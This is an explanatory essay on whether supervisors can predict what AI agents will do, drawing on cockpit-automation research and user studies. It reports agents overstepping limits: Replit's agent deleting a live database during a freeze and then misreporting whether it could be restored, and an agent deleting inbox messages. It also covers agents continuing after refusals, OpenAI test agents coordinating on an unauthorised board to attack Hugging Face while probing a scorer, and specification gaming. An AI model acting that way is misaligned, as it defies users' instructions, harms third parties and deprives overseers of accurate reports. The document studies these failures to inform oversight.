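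In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't say which way the friend will go at each junction, yet he confidently predicts that they will arrive. He would predict the same if the friend lived in a different part of the city and took a different route. People normally predict the end of a process by working through the stages in between, as an astronomer does with the planets. Here he can predict the end well, but what he knows doesn't help him predict the stages.

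This partly answers whether a mental model small enough for a person to hold can predict a learning system. Yudkowsky's model of his friend contains only three facts: the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a journey, and knows the city. That model is smaller than any adequate model of the MD-88 autopilot, and it predicts the outcome well but is almost useless for predicting the steps.

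Knowing a system's goal helps predict results in a way that knowing the odds of each step does not. The discussion under Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* concerns a program that picks chess moves at random, weighted by his estimates of how likely Kasparov is to play each one. The program would be a much weaker player because it would sometimes make dreadful moves that Kasparov never would. If Yudkowsky's estimates are sound, he should find the program's moves about as hard to guess as Kasparov's but expect very different results from the two.

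Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a stronger claim in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than people, even knowing its final goals. His proof is that a person who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can predict its decisions accurately.

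The proof establishes less than it appears to. It rules out predicting every decision, but a club chess player can still foresee many of a champion's moves, such as an obvious recapture. It also assumes that people predict unaided, when they could use another program or a copy of the system. And it covers only systems smarter than any person, although supervisors also fail to predict much weaker ones. The remaining claim is modest but important for supervision. A person can't work out in advance everything a system will do if the system is better at the job than they are.

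Yampolskiy also offers a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* noticed that a player can't guess the next move of an opponent who moves at random either, and that each bizarre move makes the player more confident of winning. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from the website Arbital, according to which a program could be less competent than people overall and still baffle them, because it looks for solutions in places where they have difficulty searching. Unpredictable steps are therefore weak evidence of superior skill, and a supervisor can't tell from them alone whether the job is going well.

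### A wrong guess about the goal

Yudkowsky's forecast depends on knowing where his friend is going. Suppose the friend has driven many visitors with suitcases who all wanted the railway station, and now assumes that anyone with a suitcase wants to go there. AI researchers call this kind of mistake goal misgeneralization. A system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour during training but the wrong behaviour in new circumstances. In a related problem, specification gaming, a system meets the objective its designers stated without doing what they meant. If a company rates a customer-service agent by how many complaints it closes, the agent can earn a good rating by closing them unanswered.

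Being wrong about an agent's goal does the most damage to a forecast of the outcome. A supervisor who fails to predict one step usually finds out when the agent takes it, but one who is wrong about the goal may watch a long series of sensible steps without noticing the mistake. For example, a passenger going to the airport may not realize that the driver is heading for the station, because the two routes can be the same for most of the way. Skill makes this worse, since a capable driver will reach the station without delay.

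Richard and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a command post. When an agent reorders the priorities of several military units, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread what the commander wants, and the new list looks the same in either case. They also cite experiments in which agents gradually departed from their assigned goals under pressure or during long tasks, and report that testers have no agreed criterion for telling such drift from reasonable adaptation.

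How often this happens depends on how developers train their systems, not on any principle. But better training can't remove the logical difficulty that any record of good behaviour, however long, fits more than one goal. The visitors who reached the station on time couldn't have known that their driver would have taken them there whatever they wanted.

### Ordinary programs and other people

Some arguments that AI is unpredictable in principle rely on claims about computer programs in general, which apply to payroll software as much as to AI agents. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a particular non-trivial behaviour. He also cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's view that the only way to find out what some complicated programs will do is to run them.

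They also leave plenty of room for prediction. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on all programs, but it doesn't stop an engineer from settling a question about one of them, as Rushby did when he searched every sequence in his model of an autopilot. Nor does it prevent anyone from working out the result of a single pass through a neural network, which takes a fixed number of operations and always finishes. Even where no shortcut exists, a less detailed forecast may be possible. Yampolskiy quotes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied simple programs that update a grid of cells step by step. They found that some of these programs are predictable when described more coarsely, even though there is no shortcut to their detailed behaviour.

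People are a better comparison for these networks than payroll software is. Human brains are at least as complicated, and nobody has a rulebook for them, but colleagues predict one another all day. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls one way of doing this the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do that. Yudkowsky's forecast about his friend is an example.

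A system that pursues goals can even be easier to predict than one that follows rules. A human co-pilot in place of the MD-88's autopilot would have levelled off at 5,000 feet even after the captain asked for a faster climb, because the co-pilot would have understood the purpose of the target altitude. The captain expected the autopilot to level off too, and in this case it surprised him because it wasn't pursuing that goal.

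One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that knowing the result without the steps is not strange. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature months ahead but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the system adjusts its actions to the circumstances to produce that result. This helps explain the airport example, but it is less reassuring for a supervisor, because a thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, while an agent with internet access has far more ways to reach its goal.

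People also rely on more than guesses about goals. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, treat the ability to predict one another as a condition of working together. According to Klein, Woods and colleagues, skilled teams acquire this ability through shared knowledge and habits of coordination developed over long experience. Organisations whose staff change too often for this use explicit procedures instead, so that a newcomer's actions are predictable to people who have never met them.

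People often guess what a teammate is thinking by asking what they would think themselves. Klein, Woods and colleagues warned in 2004 that this doesn't usually work with artificial agents. Their paper was a statement of research problems, written with agents in mind that could hardly hold a conversation. Today's language models learn from human writing, which could make it more accurate to expect human-like reasoning from them, or could just make people more confident in expecting it. Fluent explanations can lead a supervisor to assume a human kind of common sense, but most people wouldn't expect a colleague to show the sensitivity to rewording that Rabanser and colleagues measured.

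### Fifty steps and one outcome

A simple calculation shows how far forecasts of steps and outcomes can diverge. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to finish a job, and a supervisor who is watching predicts each next step correctly 95% of the time. If each prediction is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of getting all 50 right is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077,

or about 8%. The supervisor will probably have made a mistake by step 14, and will make two or three over the whole job. The table shows how quickly the chance falls at other levels of accuracy.

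| Accuracy on each step | Chance of predicting all of 10 steps | Chance of predicting all of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Suppose the agent completes this kind of job nine times out of ten. A supervisor who knows this can forecast success every time and be right 90% of the time. The outcome is easier to forecast than the exact steps because many sequences of steps lead to it. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it, open another, and still finish the job.

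The figure of 8% depends heavily on the predictions being independent. A supervisor might understand 95% of jobs perfectly and the rest not at all. Accuracy on each step would still average 95%, but the supervisor would predict the whole sequence 95% of the time. Alternatively, every job might consist of routine steps and two or three awkward decisions that the supervisor always gets wrong. Average accuracy would again be about 95%, but the supervisor would never predict a whole sequence.

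Independence is especially doubtful for agents. Richard and colleagues point out that each step an agent takes affects the next, so an early variation can change both the path and the result. The calculation avoids some of this problem by assuming that the supervisor sees each step before predicting the next. A supervisor who had to predict all 50 steps at the start would do worse, because after the agent's first departure from the predictions, the rest would describe a job it was no longer doing.

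The example also treats every wrong prediction as equally bad. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose much the same kinds of action from one run to the next but performed them in a different order. A supervisor could therefore often predict roughly what an agent would do, such as a few searches, some reading and a calculation, but not the exact sequence. Most mistakes about order do no harm, but failing to predict even one of the 50 steps is serious if that step deletes a customer's records.

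The 90% success rate is an assumption too, and a generous one for difficult work. Yudkowsky can forecast his arrival because his friend is a competent driver who knows the city. The low consistency of the 15 models means that on many tasks the same agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and if it succeeds half the time, its supervisor can't predict the outcome better than chance. Outcomes are easier to predict than steps when a task is well within the agent's abilities or so far beyond them that failure is certain, but both are hard to predict for tasks in between.

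A correct forecast of the outcome can still leave out what the supervisor most needs to know, which is how the system will get there. The friend might reach the airport by running red lights. Yampolskiy claims that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that the great majority of them are undesirable. He gives no argument for the proportion, but a supervisor can hardly assume that an agent will pick a good path. Richard and colleagues note that tests which grade only the final result miss unsafe actions on the way to it.

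### What design could change

Of the things that make these systems hard to predict, randomness is the easiest to reduce. Engineers can turn off random sampling, and with enough control over the hardware they can make runs repeatable. Repeatability would help with testing and rehearsal, but a repeatable agent can still do things nobody foresaw.

Changes through memory and updates also depend on design, but an agent that forgets everything after each job is less useful, even though it is steadier. People also remember things and change their habits, and their colleagues cope because they usually hear about the change or see it happen. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that designers must build automated agents from the beginning so that users can see what an agent is doing and will do next, and can redirect it. Like an autopilot, an agent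 that learned its behaviour can have a display of its current plan and stored notes, but the supervisor would still need some reason to believe that the agent will follow the plan.

The lack of a short rulebook is partly a result of design choices. A company can give an agent a narrower job, and researchers may find better summaries of what a network has learned. But a system that handles almost anything people ask of it will probably never have a complete description short enough for a supervisor to remember.

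Two difficulties would remain under any design. A supervisor can't foresee every step of a system that is better at the job or has information the supervisor lacks, and past good behaviour can't prove which goal a system is pursuing. Both difficulties also arise with people. A hospital manager can't predict a surgeon's next cut or be certain of the surgeon's motives, and relies instead on the surgeon's training, professional rules, and a lifetime's experience of how people behave. Supervisors of AI agents have much less of all three, but that is a practical shortage rather than one of principle.

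Supervisors can make up for some of the lost predictability by setting limits. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't at present support broad claims about how an agent will behave, but that narrower claims are within reach as methods mature. Examples are that an agent is fit for one role in a stated context, or that software checks its most consequential actions against fixed rules before they take effect. Klein, Woods and colleagues likewise favoured policies that restrict what an agent can do without relying on its cooperation. A supervisor who knows nothing about an agent's reasoning can still predict that it won't make a payment if it has no access to a payment system.

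Such a prediction is only as good as the supervisor's knowledge of the barrier. Yampolskiy quotes an argument from Arbital that people understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. People understand human psychology less well and have repeatedly discovered surprising ways to influence one another, so a supervisor who can't think of a way for an agent to talk an employee into handing over a password has little reason to conclude that none exists.

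## How well do people predict what AI agents do?

To test directly how well people predict an agent, researchers could stop it partway through a job, as with the frozen simulator, ask its supervisor what it will do next, then let it continue and check the answer. Studies so far have come close to this but haven't done it. In some, people guess a language model's answer to a single question, with no agent involved. In others, people supervise agents, but researchers mostly record whether they catch mistakes afterwards. Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 provide some of the missing evidence, because the people responsible had firm expectations about their agents and the agents did something else.

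### Guessing a model's next answer

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed testing a model's explanations by whether they help people predict its answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it then says that penguins can't, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the second answer is correct. Chen and colleagues found that explanations from the models of the time were an unreliable guide to the models' other answers, and that plausible explanations were no more reliable than implausible ones.

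People also predict what a model can do from its past successes and failures. For *Do Large Language Models Perform Like Humans Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of people judging from a model's answer to one question how it would do on another. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people trusted it with. Most people would expect someone who can solve difficult equations to be able to add up a bill, but a model that can do the first may fail at the second.

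Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a version of Chen's test with 28 volunteers and OpenAI's GPT-4. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question that required some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, along with GPT-4's answer. They then guessed how GPT-4 would answer a related question, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Hong and Roth told them to predict GPT-4's answer, whatever they themselves believed. Random guessing would be right half the time.

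| How the related question differed from the original | Correct guesses without explanation | Correct guesses with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity word changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| A related word replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| It included a supporting fact | 76% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3, another language model, wrote the question | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 wrote the question | 56% | 54% |
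| GPT-4 wrote the question | 46% | 47% |
| It reversed a background assumption | 36% | 40% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The explanations raised accuracy by two percentage points, about 14 more correct guesses in 700, which could easily be chance. The volunteers also seem to have reconsidered each question when they got the explanation, so part of any gain may come from the second attempt. Hong and Roth's claim that explanations consistently improve people's predictions is stronger than these figures support. The volunteers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

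How well volunteers predicted the model's answers depended much more on the kind of question than on the explanation. Many assumed that the model would answer the second question as it had answered the first. That works when the two questions differ only slightly. When the second question reversed an assumption, for example by supposing that France had a president instead of a king, they did worse than chance. Their written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the new question. But explanations could also mislead. One volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and was apparently wrong.

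Hong and Roth also had two language models take the volunteers' place. The explanations improved the weaker model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by 15. But on the questions that people also answered, people's guesses matched the model's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Studies that replace human predictors with a language model may therefore show gains that people don't get.

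GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may produce better explanations of their behavior. A yes-or-no answer is also much easier to predict than an agent's next step, since an agent can do far more than two things. People who are right about 60% of the time with two options would presumably do worse with many, unless the task makes the next step obvious.

People also struggle to predict a model's behavior when they have written its instructions themselves. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), about 80 people estimated how strongly a system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave, would bring out traits such as empathy. Their estimates rose and fell with the measured values, but they overestimated desirable traits by roughly 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations, a large error by the usual conventions. They underestimated sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, by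 about 0.4. The measured values came from activity inside the network, which is a stand-in for how the chatbot would treat a customer. Still, in both cases people expected their instructions to work better than they did.

Observers can also think a system has a goal that it doesn't. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Some concluded that an agent was trying to reach an exit "as safely as possible", although nothing in its reward concerned safety. Someone who believes this would expect the agent to avoid danger in a new place too, and might discover the mistake only there.

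### Supervising an agent whose work looks right

Most people who use agents don't follow every step, so they have to judge from the finished work whether the agent did what they wanted. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who could write basic Python six small programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two more, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two, it had a defect but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions and guaranteed nothing about the rest.

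Participants readily dealt with the defects that the checks caught, but they found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. The researchers chose these defects to be easy to miss, and the share ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so 39% is not a general rate at which programmers catch an agent's mistakes.

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that the final code met every requirement. This rating is the study's closest measure of prediction, because it is a forecast of how the code would do in a broader test. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they had missed a defect, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether they had fixed the defect or missed it. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their code had done in the broader test, so many learned that they had handed over faulty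 work. They caught more defects in the second half (51%, up from 28%), but their confidence hardly changed.

People's sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better sign of whether they had caught a hidden defect than their confidence was. Sixteen people caught one defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the task they got right. They also spent more time on that task without typing, which may mean they were reading and thinking. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

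More skilled programmers resolved more of the hidden defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones), although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not help, whereas pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises. A pilot spends those hours with one autopilot whose rules stay the same, while a user may mainly learn from working with an agent that it is usually right.

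A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct piece of work came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so this is only weak evidence that the effect fades. The pattern fits an earlier interviewee's remark that discovering an article the AI had invented "snapped me out of it".

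Seeing the agent's steps doesn't necessarily help either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. The screen showed the agent's plan, a description of every action and screenshots. One task was to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve attempts produced a wrong answer. The most common error was that the agent had not found the price for a child and had estimated it. This happened to six participants, and three noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two.

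In a follow-up study, twelve people judged answers that the agent had already produced, using different summaries of its work. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the gap is only weak evidence that the list works better. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, and one said they might have done it the same way.

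A supervisor who thinks like this is predicting a good outcome from a sensible plan. The passenger in the previous section could do that because he knew his friend was a competent driver, but these agents often reached a wrong price through a reasonable sequence of steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested a new display with another twelve people, who found errors faster but judged no more accurately. Those who missed an error were more confident than before that the agent was right, much as Hong and Roth's volunteers had been after reading explanations.

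Experienced users take similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites interviews in which developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code which passed its tests was correct. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews with 17 developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. Reading the plan is a natural way to predict what an agent will do. Pilots relied on the typed route in the same way, and their predictions were wrong when another target or mode took over.

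### What supervisors think they know

Cockpit researchers began by asking pilots whether the automation surprised them. In the closest counterpart for agents, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what agents do, 24% said they partly understood, and about 1% said they didn't understand at all. But almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. This may be because an interview gives people time to discover what they can't explain, though the two groups also answered in different ways.

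Nearly three-quarters of survey respondents claimed full understanding, but 63% also had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. These replies are hard to reconcile, though respondents may have meant that they understood the finished work. Several interviewees said they could follow the output but not how the agent decided what to do or when to ask permission. In Wiener's terms, they could say what the agent had done, were less sure why, and had little basis for predicting what it would do next.

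Salerno and colleagues planned a survey question about unexpected behaviour but dropped it after a trial because the ready-made answers seemed too restrictive, so there is no figure to compare with the two-thirds of 737 pilots who said that the automation still surprised them. Interviewees did describe surprises. One approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too.

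The interviewee who had approved the wrong action also described using OpenAI's Codex in a mode where it was supposed to ask before acting. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. An agent that looks for another way to finish the job after a refusal may be doing what its makers intend, and this is often useful. But a refusal can mean "not that command" or "not that whole approach", and the agent evidently interpreted the refusals more narrowly than the interviewee meant them. The interviewee could no longer rely on a refusal to know what the agent wouldn't do next.

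These percentages are self-reported by volunteers recruited partly through professional contacts and online forums, who were probably more interested in agents than most people. Of those who answered the survey's questions on permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. About 42% sometimes skipped the agent's written reasoning because they were short of time, they were tired, or there was too much of it.

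Asking people to approve every action doesn't ensure that they stop the ones they never requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action. A program reviewed the actions for another group. A third group first set its own rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing whether to allow each, forbid it or have the agent ask.

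Choosing "allow" or "never" means predicting that one answer will suit every future case. For 114 of their 140 rules, participants avoided this prediction by choosing "ask", which left the decision until the agent acted. When asked, they usually said yes. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreaching actions, of which 148 went ahead, 133 with the participant's approval. Judging from the differences Yan reports, about 40% went ahead in the group that reviewed every action individually.

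Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person can welcome an action nobody requested. The actions were also scripted, and the participants were protecting an imaginary user's money and privacy. But participants had less excuse for mistakes because the prompts described the actions in plain language and they had already judged examples of the same kinds. A supervisor who sees an unexpected action in time and approves it has in effect changed their expectations to fit the agent.

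### Three sets of events

The experiments used small, safe tasks, but the same misunderstandings can do more harm outside the laboratory. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox. Like the pilots who could not leave the approach mode, she knew what the system was doing, but it did not stop when she told it to.

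The best-known case of this kind involved Replit, whose agent builds software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was posting on X about an application he was building with the agent. He had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Most of the other details come from Lemkin.

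Lemkin's answer to "What will it do next?" was "nothing", and he was wrong. His mistake resembles the one in *Neural Transparency*, since he expected an instruction to have more effect than it did. "Why did it do that?" remained unanswered afterwards. The agent told him that it had panicked, but a language model can produce a sentence like that without any access to the cause. Lemkin had a record of the conversation and the agent's actions, and he published parts of it. He could use it to reconstruct the deletion after the data was gone, but he had no warning from it beforehand.

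The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he then found that he could. A pilot may misunderstand a mode label, but the label is normally correct. Lemkin asked the system that had caused the damage to describe it, and the description was partly false.

A year later, the AI company OpenAI was supervising about 1,200 agents in a test of their computer security abilities. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but between 11 and 13 July 2026 a large group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gave its account in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in the same month, as did the safety research group Redwood. According to METR, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message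 board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

In this case, OpenAI did not even know what its agents were doing. It expected them to be isolated, but they were working together. The attack affected another company, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR later used the plentiful records to suggest an answer to "Why did it do that?" The agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, more than to steal its answers. If so, the attack was specification gaming or close to it, and someone who knew that the agents were pursuing a score might have predicted their interest in the scorer. It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of them would cooperate, or whom they would attack. METR inferred the agents' motives from what they wrote to each other, which is better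 evidence than an explanation given to a supervisor afterwards but may still leave out what drove them.

A person can't read seventy thousand messages as they arrive, and the important ones don't stand out. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do the reading. They gave eight models records of programming sessions, cut off before the user objected to something the agent had done, and asked them to find the decision that needed checking and the evidence for it. None scored above 0.61 on any of the three measures, even with help organising the record. Each session involved one agent and one user.

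The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. A count like this depends on examining the record of what the agent did in each run, and the people examining it were looking for such actions. The count doesn't show whether anyone watching a run would have expected the agent to take an unsanctioned action.

An observer who predicted "nothing unsanctioned" for every run would have been right 92% of the time but would have missed all ten runs in which the agent did something unsanctioned. To be useful, a supervisor has to identify those runs before the action happens.

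These figures don't measure how often products fail. Some of a released model's usual safeguards were off during testing, and testers choose situations where trouble is likely. Even for the institute's own tasks, the result from 122 runs is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 4% to 14%. The 700 agents at OpenAI were in contact with each other, so they are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. Lemkin was using a commercial product, but his is a single case that became known because it went badly, and nobody has published how many similar sessions went well.

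### How far the cockpit comparison goes

Woods and Sarter linked surprises to weak feedback, gaps in the user's mental model, and automation that acts without an immediate instruction. All three appear in the events above, but in different forms.

An agent acts on its own at nearly every step, while an autopilot does so at particular moments, such as when it nears an altitude or a speed limit. Lemkin's agent, the inbox agent and the agents in OpenAI's test also did things that nobody had asked for, and Lemkin's agent did something he had forbidden. The MD-88 autopilot dropped the captain's altitude limit because of a rule that an engineer could have shown him. A Replit manual would not have listed the conditions under which the agent deletes a database during a freeze.

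Part of Lemkin's mistake was nonetheless the kind that training corrects in pilots. He assumed that an instruction would stop the agent, but telling an agent something in ordinary language doesn't enforce it, a lesson Yan also draws from the inbox case. Anyone can learn this in a minute, and knowing it would have led Lemkin to keep the live data out of the agent's reach. He still couldn't have predicted whether or when the agent would break the freeze. A pilot who fills a gap in their understanding can then predict what the automation will do, but the user of an agent may only learn which predictions to stop relying on.

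Weak feedback is where the comparison between cockpits and AI agents fits least well. The 737 and the MD-88 gave their pilots too little feedback, such as a changed label or a blank window. Agents produce a lot of output, but nobody reads most of it, and some of it is wrong, like the third item in the shopping cart. A supervisor who responds to a surprise by reading more of it may learn more about the agent's account of its actions than about the actions themselves. In the experiments, the warnings that worked came from outside the agent, such as from a failed check.

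Cockpit surprises also happened while the equipment worked as designed, and its makers could say so. Replit's chief executive did not defend the deletion that way, but it isn't obvious that any part had broken. The model generated text, and the software around it ran commands that it had the access to run. With no written rules to compare against, it is much harder to tell a malfunction from a surprise than it was for the missed descent.

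When crews in Trippe and Mauro's reports went off course, an air traffic controller usually noticed before they did. In the attack on Hugging Face, the company was similarly an outsider that saw the effects first. But a controller knows which aircraft is off course and can radio its crew within seconds. Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that the agents were probably its own.

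## What did transparency do for supervisors of conventional automation?

Many cockpit surprises happened even though the information that would have prevented them was already in the cockpit. Before the missed descent, the old cruising altitude was on one of the computer's pages, and when the MD-88 autopilot dropped its altitude limit, a small window went blank. An obvious remedy is to give supervisors better information about what the automation is doing, why, and what will happen next. Researchers call this transparency, and since about 2014 they have tested it on people supervising systems such as simulated drones, robots and nuclear plants. These are mostly conventional systems, whose designers know the rules that a display has to explain. The experiments usually measured whether transparency improved people's decisions, and only rarely whether it helped them predict what the system would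 do.

### Available data and observability

Woods and Sarter use "observability" to mean how little mental work it takes to extract meaning from the available data. Data are available if they are present somewhere, but whether they are observable also depends on who is looking, what that person expects and what else is going on. Their test is whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for.

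The labels that announce the automation's mode mainly help pilots who already expect it to change. Woods and Sarter doubt that telling pilots to look harder or call out every change would help much, and they expect little from minor improvements to the labels.

They propose three requirements for new displays. A display should show transitions as well as the current state, show what ought to happen next and when, and let a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance, without having to read and combine separate items. On the MD-88, such a display might have marked the moment when the autopilot dropped the limit and drawn the aircraft's path continuing past 5,000 feet.

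For horizontal flight, pilots already had a moving map, which draws the aircraft and the route ahead on one screen. A pilot can see where the next turn is, and a route that doubles back immediately looks wrong. The label for vertical speed mode doesn't show where the aircraft will level off, or whether it will. Woods and Sarter thought vertical navigation probably needed a display of the flight path in profile, but expected it to be much harder to design because it must relate height to both position and time.

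The incident reports that Trippe and Mauro classified provide a rough check on the praise for the map. Surprises that changed the aircraft's altitude or vertical path outnumbered those that changed its course by 81 to 35, as one would expect if the map helps. But vertical modes are more complicated, which could also explain the difference. Controllers noticed most of the course deviations before the pilots did, but only 12% of the vertical path deviations. This shows that pilots can overlook a wrong turn with a map in front of them. It doesn't show that the map is useless, because controllers can easily see an aircraft's horizontal position on radar, and crews who spotted a wrong route on the map in time may never have filed a report.

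One reason may be that the map shows the route entered in the computer, which may differ from the route the controller cleared. Pilot mistakes started 71% of the course surprises. If a crew types in the wrong waypoint, the aircraft follows the line on the map, and nothing looks abnormal unless someone compares the line with the clearance. Trippe and Mauro also call for displays that predict the flight path, so that crews can catch programming errors before the aircraft is well off course.

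### Feedback that comes too late or too often

Automation can hide a growing problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing, for example, an autopilot may keep the aircraft level by correcting more and more strongly until it reaches the limit of its authority. The crew then takes over an aircraft that is already difficult to control. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control. In a good human crew, they point out, the pilot flying would mention that the aircraft was getting harder to hold. They want displays to show when automation is having trouble, when it is taking extreme action, and when it is competing with someone else for the same control surface, as it was when the Interflug captain pushed the column against the autopilot.

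An alarm that sounds when a value crosses a threshold often comes too early or too late, as the low-speed alert did on Asiana 214. But a sound that plays whenever the autopilot moves the stabilizer would go off during normal flying. Woods and Sarter also caution against false alarms and alerts that interrupt more urgent work, to which a crew's natural response is "silence that thing!" They recommend feedback that becomes stronger in stages as the automation approaches its limits.

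Woods and Sarter's advice implies that fixing surprises one at a time is risky. If designers add an indication after every incident, the cockpit will have more data, but each item will be harder to pick out in an emergency. The Lion Air crew had several warnings at once, and none pointed to MCAS. Woods and Sarter based their arguments on experience with existing systems, so designers still had to find the right timing and strength for each signal through prototypes and tests with crews.

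### A model with three levels of information

The most widely used model of what to show came from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the information a supervisor needs about an agent, which here includes robots and planning software. The table illustrates the levels with a simulated robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. The symbols in the table's last column come from *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a systematic review of transparency experiments.

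| Level | Information for the supervisor | Example from the robot's display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and intended actions | A battery indicator and a numbered waypoint on a map |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account | A symbol showing that saving time is its priority |
| 3 | Its forecast of the outcome, with the uncertainty | A red box beside a clock for an expected delay, and a light red border around an uncertain event |

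The levels correspond roughly to Wiener's questions, but his "What will it do next?" falls under two levels. Level 1 covers the agent's intended actions, and level 3 covers their expected results. A supervisor can therefore learn what a robot is about to do without learning whether the action will succeed.

Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, while Chen and colleagues' levels describe what an interface provides. A display can contain a forecast that its user ignores, misreads or can't apply to the next situation. So adding level 3 information to a display does not necessarily improve users' projection, which researchers have to measure separately.

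Chen and colleagues didn't assume that people need to go through their levels in order. Someone under time pressure might skip the reasoning and manage with the proposed action and its likely result. The researchers expected extra information to increase workload because people have to read it, although software could offset this by doing some of the calculation, such as estimating the chance of success.

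They did not expect transparency to always increase trust, because a display that shows a system is unreliable should make its users trust it less. The aim is for people to accept the system's suggestions when they are right and override them when they are wrong. Many of the experiments report higher trust as a benefit, but it is a benefit only if the system deserved more trust than people were giving it.

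### Better decisions, mostly about good advice

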